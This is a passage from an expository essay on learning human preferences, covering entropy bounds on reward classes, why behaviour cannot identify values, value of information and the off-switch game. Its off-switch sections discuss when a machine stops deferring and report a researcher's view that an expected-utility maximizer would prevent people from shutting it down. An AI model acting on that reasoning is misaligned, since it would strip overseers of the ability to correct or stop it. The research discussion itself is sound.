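Classes based on a single optimal policy do have one attraction, which is that there can be only so many of them. Take a Markov decision process with n states and m actions in each. A deterministic policy picks one action for every state, so there are m^n such policies. If we put reward functions in the same class when the same policy is optimal, there are at most m^n classes. Entropy is highest when they are all equally likely, so

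H(C) ≤ log2(m^n) = n log2 m

Ada's helper faces two states, one where it chooses a drink and one where it sets the window, with two actions in each. The bound is 2 bits, which equals the helper's initial uncertainty. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 1,048,576 policies and the bound is 20 bits.

To get exactly n log2 m bits for an unknown environment, Harwood and colleagues had to assume a prior that treats all actions alike. The upper bound doesn't require this assumption because it comes from counting policies, and it applies equally well to unknown values.

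Ties can raise the bound. When several actions are equally good, we can either use a rule to choose one or classify reward functions by their full set of best actions. With the full set, a state with m actions has 2^m − 1 possibilities, and Ada's bound rises from 2 bits to 2 × log2 3 ≈ 3.17 bits. The bound can also rise because the states must include everything the policy can respond to. If the right drink depends on what Ada had on each of the last ten days, every possible ten-day history counts as a separate state.

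The bound holds even if value functions are continuous. Suppose Ada's preference for tea over coffee could be anywhere from −8 to 8 points, with every value equally likely. The differential entropy is log2 16, or 4 bits. Which drink she prefers accounts for 1 bit, and the strength of the preference accounts for the other 3. Changing the unit of utility would change the differential entropy, but the uncertainty about which drink to make would still be 1 bit. So we can measure how uncertain the helper is about what to do, even though there is no natural measure of its uncertainty about the strength of Ada's preference.

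*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows what such a class looks like inside. It uses a definition from a 2019 paper by Brown and Niekum, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and w is the list of weights. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π. The class of π contains every w that satisfies

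w · (μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s and every action b. In other words, the agent never gains by departing from π. If the only features are tea and coffee, the class of "make tea" contains all weights that make tea at least as good as coffee. These include (10, 0), (1, 0) and (−50, −60). They also include (0, 0), which belongs to the class of "make coffee" too. Multiplying w by a positive number never breaks an inequality, so no class of this kind can fix the unit.

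A helper that averages over candidates needs exactly this unit. These classes also leave out the order of the other options. With three drinks, identifying Ada's favourite takes at most log2 3 = 1.58 bits, but ranking all three takes up to log2 6 = 2.58 bits. The helper would need the extra bit if the favourite ran out. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the order of all policies, because practical learning algorithms may not find the best one.

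Bajgar and colleagues classify reward functions in a way that preserves some information about stakes. Their learner has a provisional policy and, for each alternative action, tries to find out whether the policy's action is at least as good, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much, where ε is the total loss the designer will accept. If the loss at every step is less than ε(1 − γ), the total loss is less than ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε. With n states and m actions, there are three possible answers for each of the m − 1 alternatives in each state, so there are at most n(m − 1) log2 3 bits to learn. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is about 48 bits, compared with 20 for the optimal policy alone.

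### If the circumstances widen

Suppose engineers build a machine that can remove one star from the distant galaxy, and the helper knows that the galaxy now has an odd number of stars. Running the machine gains 100 points if Ada prefers an even number and loses 100 if she prefers an odd one. A helper that still has both candidate preferences can calculate that the expected gain is zero and that it should ask her.

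If a helper merged them by deleting the term for the stars, it will treat the machine as worthless and have no reason to ask. If it merged them by keeping the "even" member of each class as a representative, it will be certain that Ada wants an even number. It would then give up the right drink to run the machine, losing 10 points for an expected gain of zero. Deleting the term is therefore safer than keeping an arbitrary representative, and keeping a record of the deletion is safer still.

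We could avoid the problem by considering more circumstances from the start. Under the definition in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the preference about the stars is not idle, because in some environments an action would change their number. This is why the paper can claim that identifying the class is enough for perfect generalisation to new tasks. But the learner then has much more to learn, and the guarantee covers only tasks with the same states. If the helper's states don't record the number of stars, the guarantee won't help when the machine arrives.

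Ellis and colleagues take a middle course and define the classes by the setting in which the robot will eventually work. In one of the simulations where their method beat the entropy-based one, a robot learns where a patient wants a spoon. It asks its questions using one make of arm, but the designers want a reward function that works on another. In a more abstract test, the reward depends on 15 features, 10 of which change distribution between settings. However, the designer has to supply examples of what the robot might do in the new setting, so the method prepares it only for changes that somebody has foreseen.

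### If someone else has to decide

Ada's choices don't depend on her unit of utility or its zero point, but the unit and zero point can matter to someone who weighs her interests against another person's. Suppose the helper can make only one pot for Ada and her brother Ben to share. Ada gives tea 10 points and coffee 0, and Ben gives coffee 5 and tea 0, so tea has the higher total. But giving tea 1 point and coffee 0 would describe Ada's choices just as well, and then coffee would have the higher total.

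This is the same problem as with the mixture, except that it involves people instead of candidates. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) describes the two problems as formally analogous.

The difficulty arises in practice when a system learns a separate reward function for each user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) reports that functions learned from pairwise choices had vastly different scales, which made it hard to see where users disagreed. It explains that pairwise choices show only the order of the options, and gives the example of one function that scores two options 100 and 50 and another that scores them 50 and 0. The gap is 50 in both cases, so the example shows only that choices don't fix the zero point. If a person chooses as the Boltzmann model predicts,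 how often they pick the lower-scored option does reveal the size of the gap, but only relative to how reliable they are.

Moving one person's zero point doesn't affect a decision based on the total, but it can affect one based on who is worst off:

| | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 3 |
| Total, after subtracting 20 from Ada's scores | −8 | −12 |
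| Lowest score, after subtracting 20 from Ada's scores | −10 | −17 |

Tea has the higher total before and after the change. A helper that maximizes the lowest score switches from coffee to tea, because after the change Ada has the lowest score whichever drink the helper chooses. *MPO* (2025) warns of this problem when language models are trained on several reward functions at once. If one function scores every response lower than all the others do, it will largely determine the result. The paper's remedy is to put all the functions on a shared scale first.

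### Idle preferences and common scales

A preference that nobody can act on can still change a decision, depending on how we put people's utilities on a common scale. One popular method rescales each person's utilities so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. Ada's outcomes run from 0 to 111 points, so the right drink is worth 10/111, or about 0.09, to her. Suppose Ben cares about coffee (5 points) and the window (1 point) but not about stars. The right drink is then worth 5/6, or about 0.83, to him, and the helper makes coffee. If we leave out the stars, the right drink is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, to Ada, and the helper makes tea.

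We can prevent this by taking the best and worst only from what the helper can bring about. The stars add the same expected amount to all the helper's policies, so they don't change Ada's scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* takes this approach, and excludes any utility function whose expected value is the same under every policy. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favors using all the sets of options the decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each is. It rejects the philosopher Andrew Sepielli's proposal to use every conceivable option, which would let the stars affect Ada's scale again.

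The same paper argues tentatively that the best common scale is one on which every utility function has the same variance, because this gives each equal influence. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objects that such a scale can respond to facts that nobody cares about. For example, a helper might have two candidate utility functions for one person. The tea candidate has probability 1/3, values tea 1 point above coffee and gives the window no weight. The coffee candidate has probability 2/3, values coffee 1 point above tea and also values a shut window 2 points above an open one. A coin decides whether the helper will choose the drink or the window, so the helper has four policies, each pairing a drink choice with a window choice. It treats these policies as equally likely when it calculates the variance.

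| | Without the star's colour | With the star's colour |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 4 | 8 |
| Standard deviation, tea candidate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation, coffee candidate | 0.559 | 0.433 |
| Weight for tea | 1/3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Weight for coffee | 2/3 ÷ 0.559 = 1.19 | 2/3 ÷ 0.433 = 1.54 |
| The helper makes | tea | coffee |

In the right-hand column, the helper sees whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue before it sets the window, so it could open the window for one colour and shut it for the other. These extra policies have middling results, so the coffee candidate's standard deviation falls and its weight rises. The helper switches to coffee, although the star doesn't matter under either candidate. Rescaling by the best and worst policies avoids this, because the extra policies are neither the best nor the worst.

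We could also fix the variance method by ignoring policies that respond to the colour, but we would have to know beforehand that the colour was irrelevant. When a helper has to put value functions on a common scale, the practical argument therefore also requires that the method for setting the scale not depend on anything the model leaves out.

### If the idle preference is evidence

The helper has assumed that Ada's three preferences are independent. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of people who prefer an even number of stars prefer tea, and 90 per cent of those who prefer an odd number prefer coffee. Asking Ada about the stars now gives the helper 0.531 bits about the drink, as much as it got from watching her choose one. The preference about the stars is still idle, and the drink and the window still account for 2 bits in total. But a question about an idle preference can provide information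 about a preference that affects action.

The helper can still delete the 100 points from its utility functions, as long as it treats Ada's preference about the stars as a fact about her that may be useful evidence. If it forgets this fact, it can make mistakes even when it keeps her answers. Suppose Ada says on Monday and again on Tuesday that she prefers an even number. A helper that treats the two answers as independent clues about the drink will multiply the odds of tea by 9 each time and become 98.8 per cent confident. The helper should be 90 per cent confident, because the second answer only repeats the first.

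Ellis and colleagues tested a learner that relies on a link of this sort. It asked which of two comments on a veterinary forum was better written, although the aim was to judge comments on a philosophy forum. A system that will only ever rank philosophy comments never has to act on preferences between veterinary ones, but people may find those preferences much easier to give. Here too, the learner did better with questions chosen for the new setting. The comments were real but the people were simulated, and each simulated person judged both forums by the same weights for tone, readability and relevance. The experiment shows that a learner can use such a link when it exists, but not how often real people's preferences are linked in this way.

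## Can behaviour hide a difference that does matter?

A helper can safely leave out a preference that would never change what the helper does, but it can't leave one out just because Ada's behaviour doesn't reveal it. If Ada's house has only ever had coffee, nobody can tell from what she drinks whether she would rather have tea, but a helper that is about to go shopping needs to know. Ada's behaviour can also reveal a preference that makes no difference to anything the helper can do, such as when she mentions that she hopes the number of stars is even.

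Watching someone for longer doesn't always reveal what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof using two people who would leave exactly the same record, however long, although one wants tea and the other wants coffee. A helper that relies only on the record will make tea with the same probability q for both. The tea drinker gets the right drink with probability q and the coffee drinker with probability at most 1 − q, so one of them gets the wrong drink at least half the time. The proof covers only passive records, so a helper that can ask a question may still tell the two people apart.

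### One policy, many explanations

People's actions depend on both what they want and how well they choose. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore describe a person by a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's good sense, habits and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They consider the best case for an observer, in which it already knows what the person would do in every situation and further watching would teach it nothing.

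Even then, some explanations fit any policy. The person may be fully rational, with a reward function that gives 1 point for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. Or the person may be anti-rational, always picking the worst option, with the same reward function multiplied by −1. Or the person may want nothing and just follow the policy. A planner that ignores the reward function is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule any of them out.

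Suppose that every morning Ada takes whichever tin is at the front of the shelf and makes what is in it. All these explanations predict exactly that:

| What Ada wants | How she chooses | What the helper should make her |
|---|---|---|
| tea | grabs the front tin without looking | tea |
| coffee | grabs the front tin without looking | coffee |
| whatever is in the front tin | always takes the best option | the drink at the front |
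| whatever is in the back tin | always takes the worst option | the drink at the back |
| nothing | follows a fixed habit | either |

When Daniel Filan raised the anti-rational explanation on the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that we can't distinguish it from the rational one without additional assumptions.

A wrong guess can be expensive. A helper's regret is the best expected return it could have achieved minus the return it does achieve. Whatever the helper does, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to a fixed amount:

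(best − achieved) + (achieved − worst) = best − worst

One of the two losses must therefore be at least half the gap between best and worst. If one drink is worth 1 point and the other −1, a helper that picks tea may lose 2 points, and one that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever drink is right. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general version of this bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

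Even someone who knows exactly how an agent works may not be able to tell what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong imagines an agent whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then switch to a different button, and switch back if the outsider presses X again. Pressing X might be a kind of coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent really wants, or it might free the agent from annoying social obligations, or change which button gives it pleasure. Someone who wanted to do the agent a favour would need to know which it was before deciding whether to press X.

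### The simplest explanation

Most of the explanations in Ada's table look contrived, but simplicity is a weak basis for choosing among them. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity). Take the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the person's behaviour. A short piece of code can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines can turn that policy into the fully rational explanation, the anti-rational one, or the one in which the person wants nothing. None of these three can therefore be much longer than the simplest pair.

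They also prove that simplicity can't reliably distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Suppose Ada's behaviour fits an explanation in which she loves tea and follows a certain rule for making choices. Then another explanation of nearly the same length also fits, in which she hates tea and follows a different rule. The proofs assume a programming language in which the steps for turning one explanation into the other are short. Anyone could design a language that gives the right explanation a one-symbol name, but only if they already knew which explanation was right.

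The theorem leaves open whether the explanation we would accept is among the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it isn't, but they call this a conjecture. An acceptable explanation has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable explanation would have to include that difference, while one that treats every choice as exactly what the person wanted includes no mistakes. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them, so the policy alone may not settle which choices count as mistakes.

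Critics of this step argue that a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available, because human behaviour is complicated too. If people really do act by pursuing wants with a flawed planner, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might contain those wants and that planner. The contrived explanations would then be slightly longer, since they would need the same program plus a few extra lines. That difference could be enough, because if every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The critics add that physicists face a similar problem, since they could replace any law of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet they still prefer simple laws.

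The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Someone who only wants to predict Ada can use any explanation in the table, because they all predict the same behaviour. The helper has to separate what she wants from how she chooses, and nothing guarantees that the shortest program separates the two where we would. But the critics are right that nobody has proved the conjecture. The theorem shows that several very different explanations are nearly tied for simplicity, but not which of them is simplest.

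### What people assume about one another

People often agree about what someone else wants. If Ada takes a sip, grimaces and says "I thought this was tea", hardly anyone would conclude that she wanted coffee. But the grimace and the remark are only more behaviour, and a contrived planner that wanted coffee could produce them too. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone can't supply them. They see their result as a reason to give machines such assumptions, and they hope a small number will be enough.

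The discussion below Armstrong's post concerns how many assumptions it would take to rule out the wrong reward functions. One commenter said that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this observation alone rules out the explanations that he is anti-rational or that he has no wants, and that many such examples would eliminate most of the harmful reward functions. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He said that a designer who has ruled them all out has in effect written the right one by hand.

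Another commenter worried about assumptions that are nearly true. Suppose a machine assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If our actions are making a dystopia more likely for reasons we don't understand, the machine may infer that we want the dystopia.

Even among ordinary models of choice, how much we can learn about a person's preferences depends on how we assume they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to choose well. If we assume only that the person's average loss from bad choices eventually disappears, we can learn the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how the other options compare. If we assume a noisily rational chooser, we can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each situation. But someone who fit this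 model perfectly would have to know exactly how good every option is, and few people do.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for two more things that affect choices: how much attention people pay, and a default that draws them towards one option whatever it is worth. For tea against coffee,

log odds of tea = attention × (reward of tea − reward of coffee) + default

If Ada takes tea 90 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2. At least three accounts of her give this number:

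| Account of Ada | Attention × difference in reward | Default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea better by 10 points | 0.22 × 10 = 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| She likes coffee better by 10 points, but tea is much easier to reach | 0.22 × (−10) = −2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| She isn't paying attention | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Watching more mornings would give the helper a better estimate of the 2.2, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from her tastes and how much from the default. Moving the tins might show this, if the helper can assume that the move changes the default but not her tastes.

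### Beliefs that look like values

A shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. De Font-Reaulx (2025) notes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that prior information can help, since a shopper known to hate anchovies has probably made a mistake. But false beliefs can repeatedly produce the same choices as unusual values.

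This can happen when utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of something depends on which state of the world occurs. Suppose Cara and Dev are packing for a day out. Rain protection is useful only if it rains, and sun protection only if it stays dry. They disagree about the weather, and they also disagree about how much protection matters in each kind of weather:

| | Probability of rain | Points per unit in rain | Points per unit when dry | Expected value of a unit of rain protection | Expected value of a unit of sun protection |
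|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Dev | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

Cara and Dev will choose alike whatever we offer them, because only the products of probability and points affect their choices, and those products are the same for both.

Now a helper who knows that the probability of rain is 0.9 has to choose between one unit of rain protection and ten units of sun protection:

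| | One unit of rain protection | Ten units of sun protection | The helper packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 | rain protection |
| Dev | 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 | 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5 | sun protection |

On their own, both would have packed the sun protection, because by their own estimates it is worth 10 points against 2. A helper that copied their choices would serve Cara badly. To do better, it has to combine its own knowledge of the weather with each person's values, which it can't learn from their choices.

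Watching how Cara and Dev respond to evidence wouldn't tell them apart either. Suppose both think that clouds are three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. When they see clouds, each multiplies the odds of rain by 3. For both, a unit of rain protection goes from being worth twice as much as a unit of sun protection to being worth six times as much. They would begin to differ only if both accepted the helper's figure of 0.9, which would multiply Cara's odds by 9 and Dev's by only 2.25. The helper could also ask them how likely they think rain is. Savage's theory avoids the problem by assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state, which makes it possible to work out people's probabilities from their choices.

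The problem also arises when one decision leads to another. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both preferences and beliefs. One can always fit the data perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, but this only restates the behaviour. Researchers can make progress by fixing either the preferences or the beliefs. Researchers studying professional tennis players assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could then infer how the players thought different serves would affect their chances of winning. Experiments that change people's surroundings may also help.

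### Rewards that leave no trace

In all these cases the helper could do something to learn more, such as asking a question or moving a tin. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, describes an agent that has no such option. At each step it chooses one of two actions, plus or minus, and ends up in either a good state worth 1 point or a bad state worth 0. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one. Under the other, the effects are reversed. The agent knows what each state is worth, but the two states look identical to it, so it cannot find out by experiment which hypothesis is true.

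Yet the best policy is always to choose plus under the first hypothesis and always to choose minus under the second. The agent starts in a neutral state worth half a point. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew which hypothesis was true would earn 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5 points. An agent that considers the hypotheses equally likely expects 5 points whatever it does. An agent that is 60 per cent confident in the first hypothesis should always choose plus, though it would never find out whether this was right. So a difference that no observation can reveal may still determine which action is best, and a model that left it out would give the agent no reason to choose plus.

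The agent in this example knows the reward function, so its uncertainty is about a fact. But swapping the names of the two states under one hypothesis makes the uncertainty about values. The agent then knows where each action leads but not which state is the good one.

Kosoy compares the agent to someone who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster even though the world would behave the same whether or not it existed. To rule out such preferences, Kosoy proposes that rewards depend only on "instrumental states". Two of these states count as different only if some course of action would lead to different probabilities of what the agent observes. Kosoy proves that if such a reward function is suitably continuous and averages properly over lotteries, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

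The experiment may damage what the agent values. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box and can open a shutter to look at them, but opening the shutter sets off machinery that ruins them. The restriction also allows rewards that the agent doesn't normally see. A donor to a malaria charity may never meet the person whose life the donation saved, but someone could check that the person is alive.

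This exclusion is different from leaving out idle preferences. It removes rewards that no experiment could estimate, including those in the example with plus and minus, where the reward determines the best action. Kosoy has a good reason to exclude them, since no learning method could guarantee good results if they were allowed. But this limit on what an agent can learn doesn't make the two actions equally good.

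### Values that have not come up yet

Most values that a person's behaviour hasn't revealed are much more ordinary than Ada's preference about the stars. De Font-Reaulx would not want a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. A single encounter with one would reveal this preference, whereas no situation Ada could get into would let her act on hers. A helper that dropped every value it had not yet seen in action would treat the two alike, and might consider it acceptable to store scorpions in the bedroom.

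De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting such values the value generalization problem. The problem becomes more serious as machines become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has ever reacted to. Statistics about other people can help, just as Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. But these methods need precedents, which may not exist for a very personal situation or a new kind of catastrophe.

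The proposed alternative is to infer values from other values. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom because we assume that the stranger values health, and we know what scorpions can do. The paper gives a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The sum runs over the other outcomes x that o might affect, and Impact is the expected value with regard to x if o happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose a sting would be worth −200 points to Ada, and she believes that a scorpion in her bedroom would raise the chance of a sting from 0 to 30 per cent. The impact is 0.3 × (−200) − 0 = −60 points. The helper can work out the impact without having seen her near a scorpion.

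This requires the helper to know why Ada values things. In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A system that records only that she values being vaccinated will miss that she values not having the flu, so it will not revise its record if it learns that she is already immune. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to severe misalignment, because the system pursues the means at the expense of the end.

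The paper reports no experiment. De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal by pointing out how well people predict each other's values and by citing neuroscience research suggesting that the brain computes expected values. This evidence makes it plausible that many of our values are connected in the way the formula describes, but we don't know how accurately a machine could use those connections.

The formula also has two gaps. First, it uses the person's own probabilities, so the problem with Cara and Dev returns. Miriam's vaccination might be worth 15 points to her because she gives the flu −100 and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by 15 percentage points, or because she gives it −30 and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by 50. Second, the formula can't supply r(o). If Ada loved scorpions for their own sake, her feelings about stings wouldn't reveal it. Her preference about the stars consists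 entirely of r(o), because the number of stars doesn't affect anything else she cares about, so the helper could know all her other values and still be at fifty-fifty about this one.

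## What is a bit of information about values worth?

An answer about the stars and an answer about the drink each give Ada's helper one bit, but only the answer about the drink would help it serve her better. What an answer is worth depends on what the helper would do with it.

### Uncertainty and caution

It seems natural that a machine that is unsure what someone wants will act cautiously until it finds out. But as michaelcohen points out, an agent that expects to learn nothing more will simply act on the mixture, however high its entropy. (The AI Alignment Forum dates the post to March 2023, but it seems to be several years older, because a review of alignment work from 2018–19 links to it.)

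Suppose the helper is considering throwing out a box of Ada's old letters. It thinks she is equally likely to be glad of the space, which would be worth 110 points to her, or heartbroken, which would be worth −100. Throwing the letters out has an expected value of 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 5 points, and keeping them has 0. A helper that will never be able to ask Ada should throw them out, although it has a full bit of uncertainty about a serious matter. A helper with the same beliefs that can ask her tonight should wait, because it can then throw them out only if she is glad, which is worth 0.5 × 110 = 55 points on average.

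michaelcohen therefore suggests that people who hope to make machines safe through uncertainty about utility should think about expected information gain instead. The post measures this by how far the agent expects its beliefs to move, in relative entropy, over the next m steps. This has a worrying consequence, because the expected gain runs out as the agent learns. In the comments, Rohin Shah questioned the post's claim that this happens quickly, since the theorem it cites shows only that the gain eventually approaches zero. michaelcohen replied that the gains over all steps probably add up to a finite total. Either way, the agent needs to understand the person fairly well by the time it stops expecting to learn. Shah added that it needn't understand everything, since a household robot that cleans regularly is fine even if it never works out the best schedule.

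A helper should wait only if it might learn something that would change what it does. Expected information gain alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile. A helper that expects to hear about the stars tonight expects to gain one bit, but it has no reason to delay Ada's tea.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The machine's goal is whatever the person wants, but only the person knows how good the action would be.

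The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the game with Rob, a machine that could book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob is unsure how much the booking is worth to her and treats every value from −40 to 60 points as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob lets Alice decide, she will allow the booking only when its value is positive. That happens 60 per cent of the time, and the average value is then 30, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, 8 more than booking at once.

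Now suppose the booking could be worth anything from 10 to 110 points. The interval is still 100 points wide, so the differential entropy of Rob's uncertainty is the same as before. But Alice would approve the booking whatever its value, so Rob gains nothing by deferring to her. He has a reason to defer only if the action might be bad as well as good.

Rob may also do well to wait for an Alice who makes mistakes. In the original example, the good bookings contribute 18 points to the average and the bad ones −8. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever is at stake, waiting is worth

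18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 18 − 26e

This is more than the 10 points from booking at once as long as e is below about 31 per cent.

The incentive to wait disappears as Rob learns. If it already knew that the hotel was worth 25 points to Alice, waiting could only give her a chance to refuse by mistake. Shah accepted this consequence in the discussion of michaelcohen's post. He worried instead that a designer can't easily guarantee that the candidates include the true utility function, or that the machine will interpret its evidence correctly. If those problems were somehow solved, he thought it would be fine for a machine to maximize expected utility, even though it would then prevent people from shutting it down.

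### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, Alice knows everything Rob knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files, and a machine has written code to do it. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

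| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average. The average across the two users is 1 point.

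The user and the machine do better if the machine runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits for approval only when it has code for version 2.0. The user still refuses if the computer has version 1.0 and agrees if it has version 2.0. The four cases then give 3, −1, 0 and 5, for an average of 1.75. If the user and the machine could tell each other what they know, they would run only code that suits the computer and average 2.

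Garber and colleagues prove that if one player's observations add nothing to what the other knows, the better-informed player can make every decision without loss. This covers the original game, where the machine can safely leave everything to Alice. When each player knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information, or the machine less, can counterintuitively make it best for the machine to wait less often. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect. Better information still never lowers the expected score of the best pair of policies.

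So a designer can't rely on better-informed users to make a machine defer more. The model also assumes that the machine has exactly the person's goals, though people may most want an off switch when they doubt that it does. And it assumes that asking is free. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results about the original game need this assumption.

### The value of perfect information

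The value of perfect information is the amount an agent expects to gain by learning the truth before it acts:

value = E[max u] − max E[u]

To calculate E[max u], we let the agent find out which candidate is true, choose the best action for that candidate, and average the results. To calculate max E[u], we make it choose a single action for the whole mixture. For Ada's three preferences, this gives:

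| Preference | Bits | Expected points if the helper knows | Expected points if it doesn't | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Window | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stars | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If an interruption loses Ada one point, the helper should ask about the drink but not the window. These figures are for a single morning. If the helper will make her a drink on 100 mornings and has no other way to learn her preference, knowing it is worth 500 points.

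No observation can be worth more than perfect information, but an imperfect one may be worth as much or nearly as much. Alice's yes or no gives Rob 0.97 bits and leaves Rob very unsure what the hotel is worth to her. Her answer is still worth 8 points, as much as knowing the exact number, because the exact number wouldn't change the booking. Ada picks her favourite drink 90 per cent of the time, so watching her choose once gives the helper 0.531 bits. The helper can then expect 9 points instead of 5, so the observation is worth 4 points.

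If Ada took tea on the first morning, the helper expects to gain 0.211 bits by watching her on the second. If she takes tea again, it will make tea. If she takes coffee, the odds return to fifty-fifty, and tea is still as good a choice as coffee. So the second observation is worth nothing by itself, but two more observations together are worth something, because Ada might take coffee both times, and the helper would then switch. Going with the majority of three mornings gives her the right drink 97.2 per cent of the time, which is worth 9.72 points, or 0.72 more than stopping after one. A helper that considered only one observation at a time would stop too early.

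### A measure of uncertainty that depends on the stakes

If the helper thinks Ada prefers tea with probability p, knowing her preference is worth 10 × min(p, 1 − p) points:

| Probability of tea | Bits | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Like entropy, the value falls to zero as the helper becomes certain. In 1962, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed counting any non-negative function of the probabilities as a measure of uncertainty if no observation is expected to increase it. This condition is equivalent to concavity, which means that the function's value at the average of two distributions is at least the average of its values at each.

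The value of perfect information, E[max u] − max E[u], passes the test for a measure of uncertainty. E[max u] is a sum weighted by the candidates' probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. The expected score of any one action is also linear, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex, so max E[u] is convex. Subtracting a convex function from a linear one gives a concave function. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when one candidate is certain, because both terms then equal the score of the best action for that candidate.

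In this example, the value is 10 points times the probability that the helper's best guess about the drink is wrong. That probability is a reasonable measure of uncertainty for someone who has to act because it passes DeGroot's test, even though it doesn't meet Shannon's requirement about stages.

Entropy also passes DeGroot's test, and it is the value of perfect information for one particular decision. Suppose an agent's only task is to announce a probability for every candidate, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. If it knows the truth, it announces 1 and scores log2 1 = 0. If it doesn't, the best it can do is announce its real probabilities, which gives an expected score of Σ p log2 p = −H. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 0 − (−H) = H. A bit is worth exactly one point to an agent scored this way, but not necessarily to Ada's helper, which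 has a different job.

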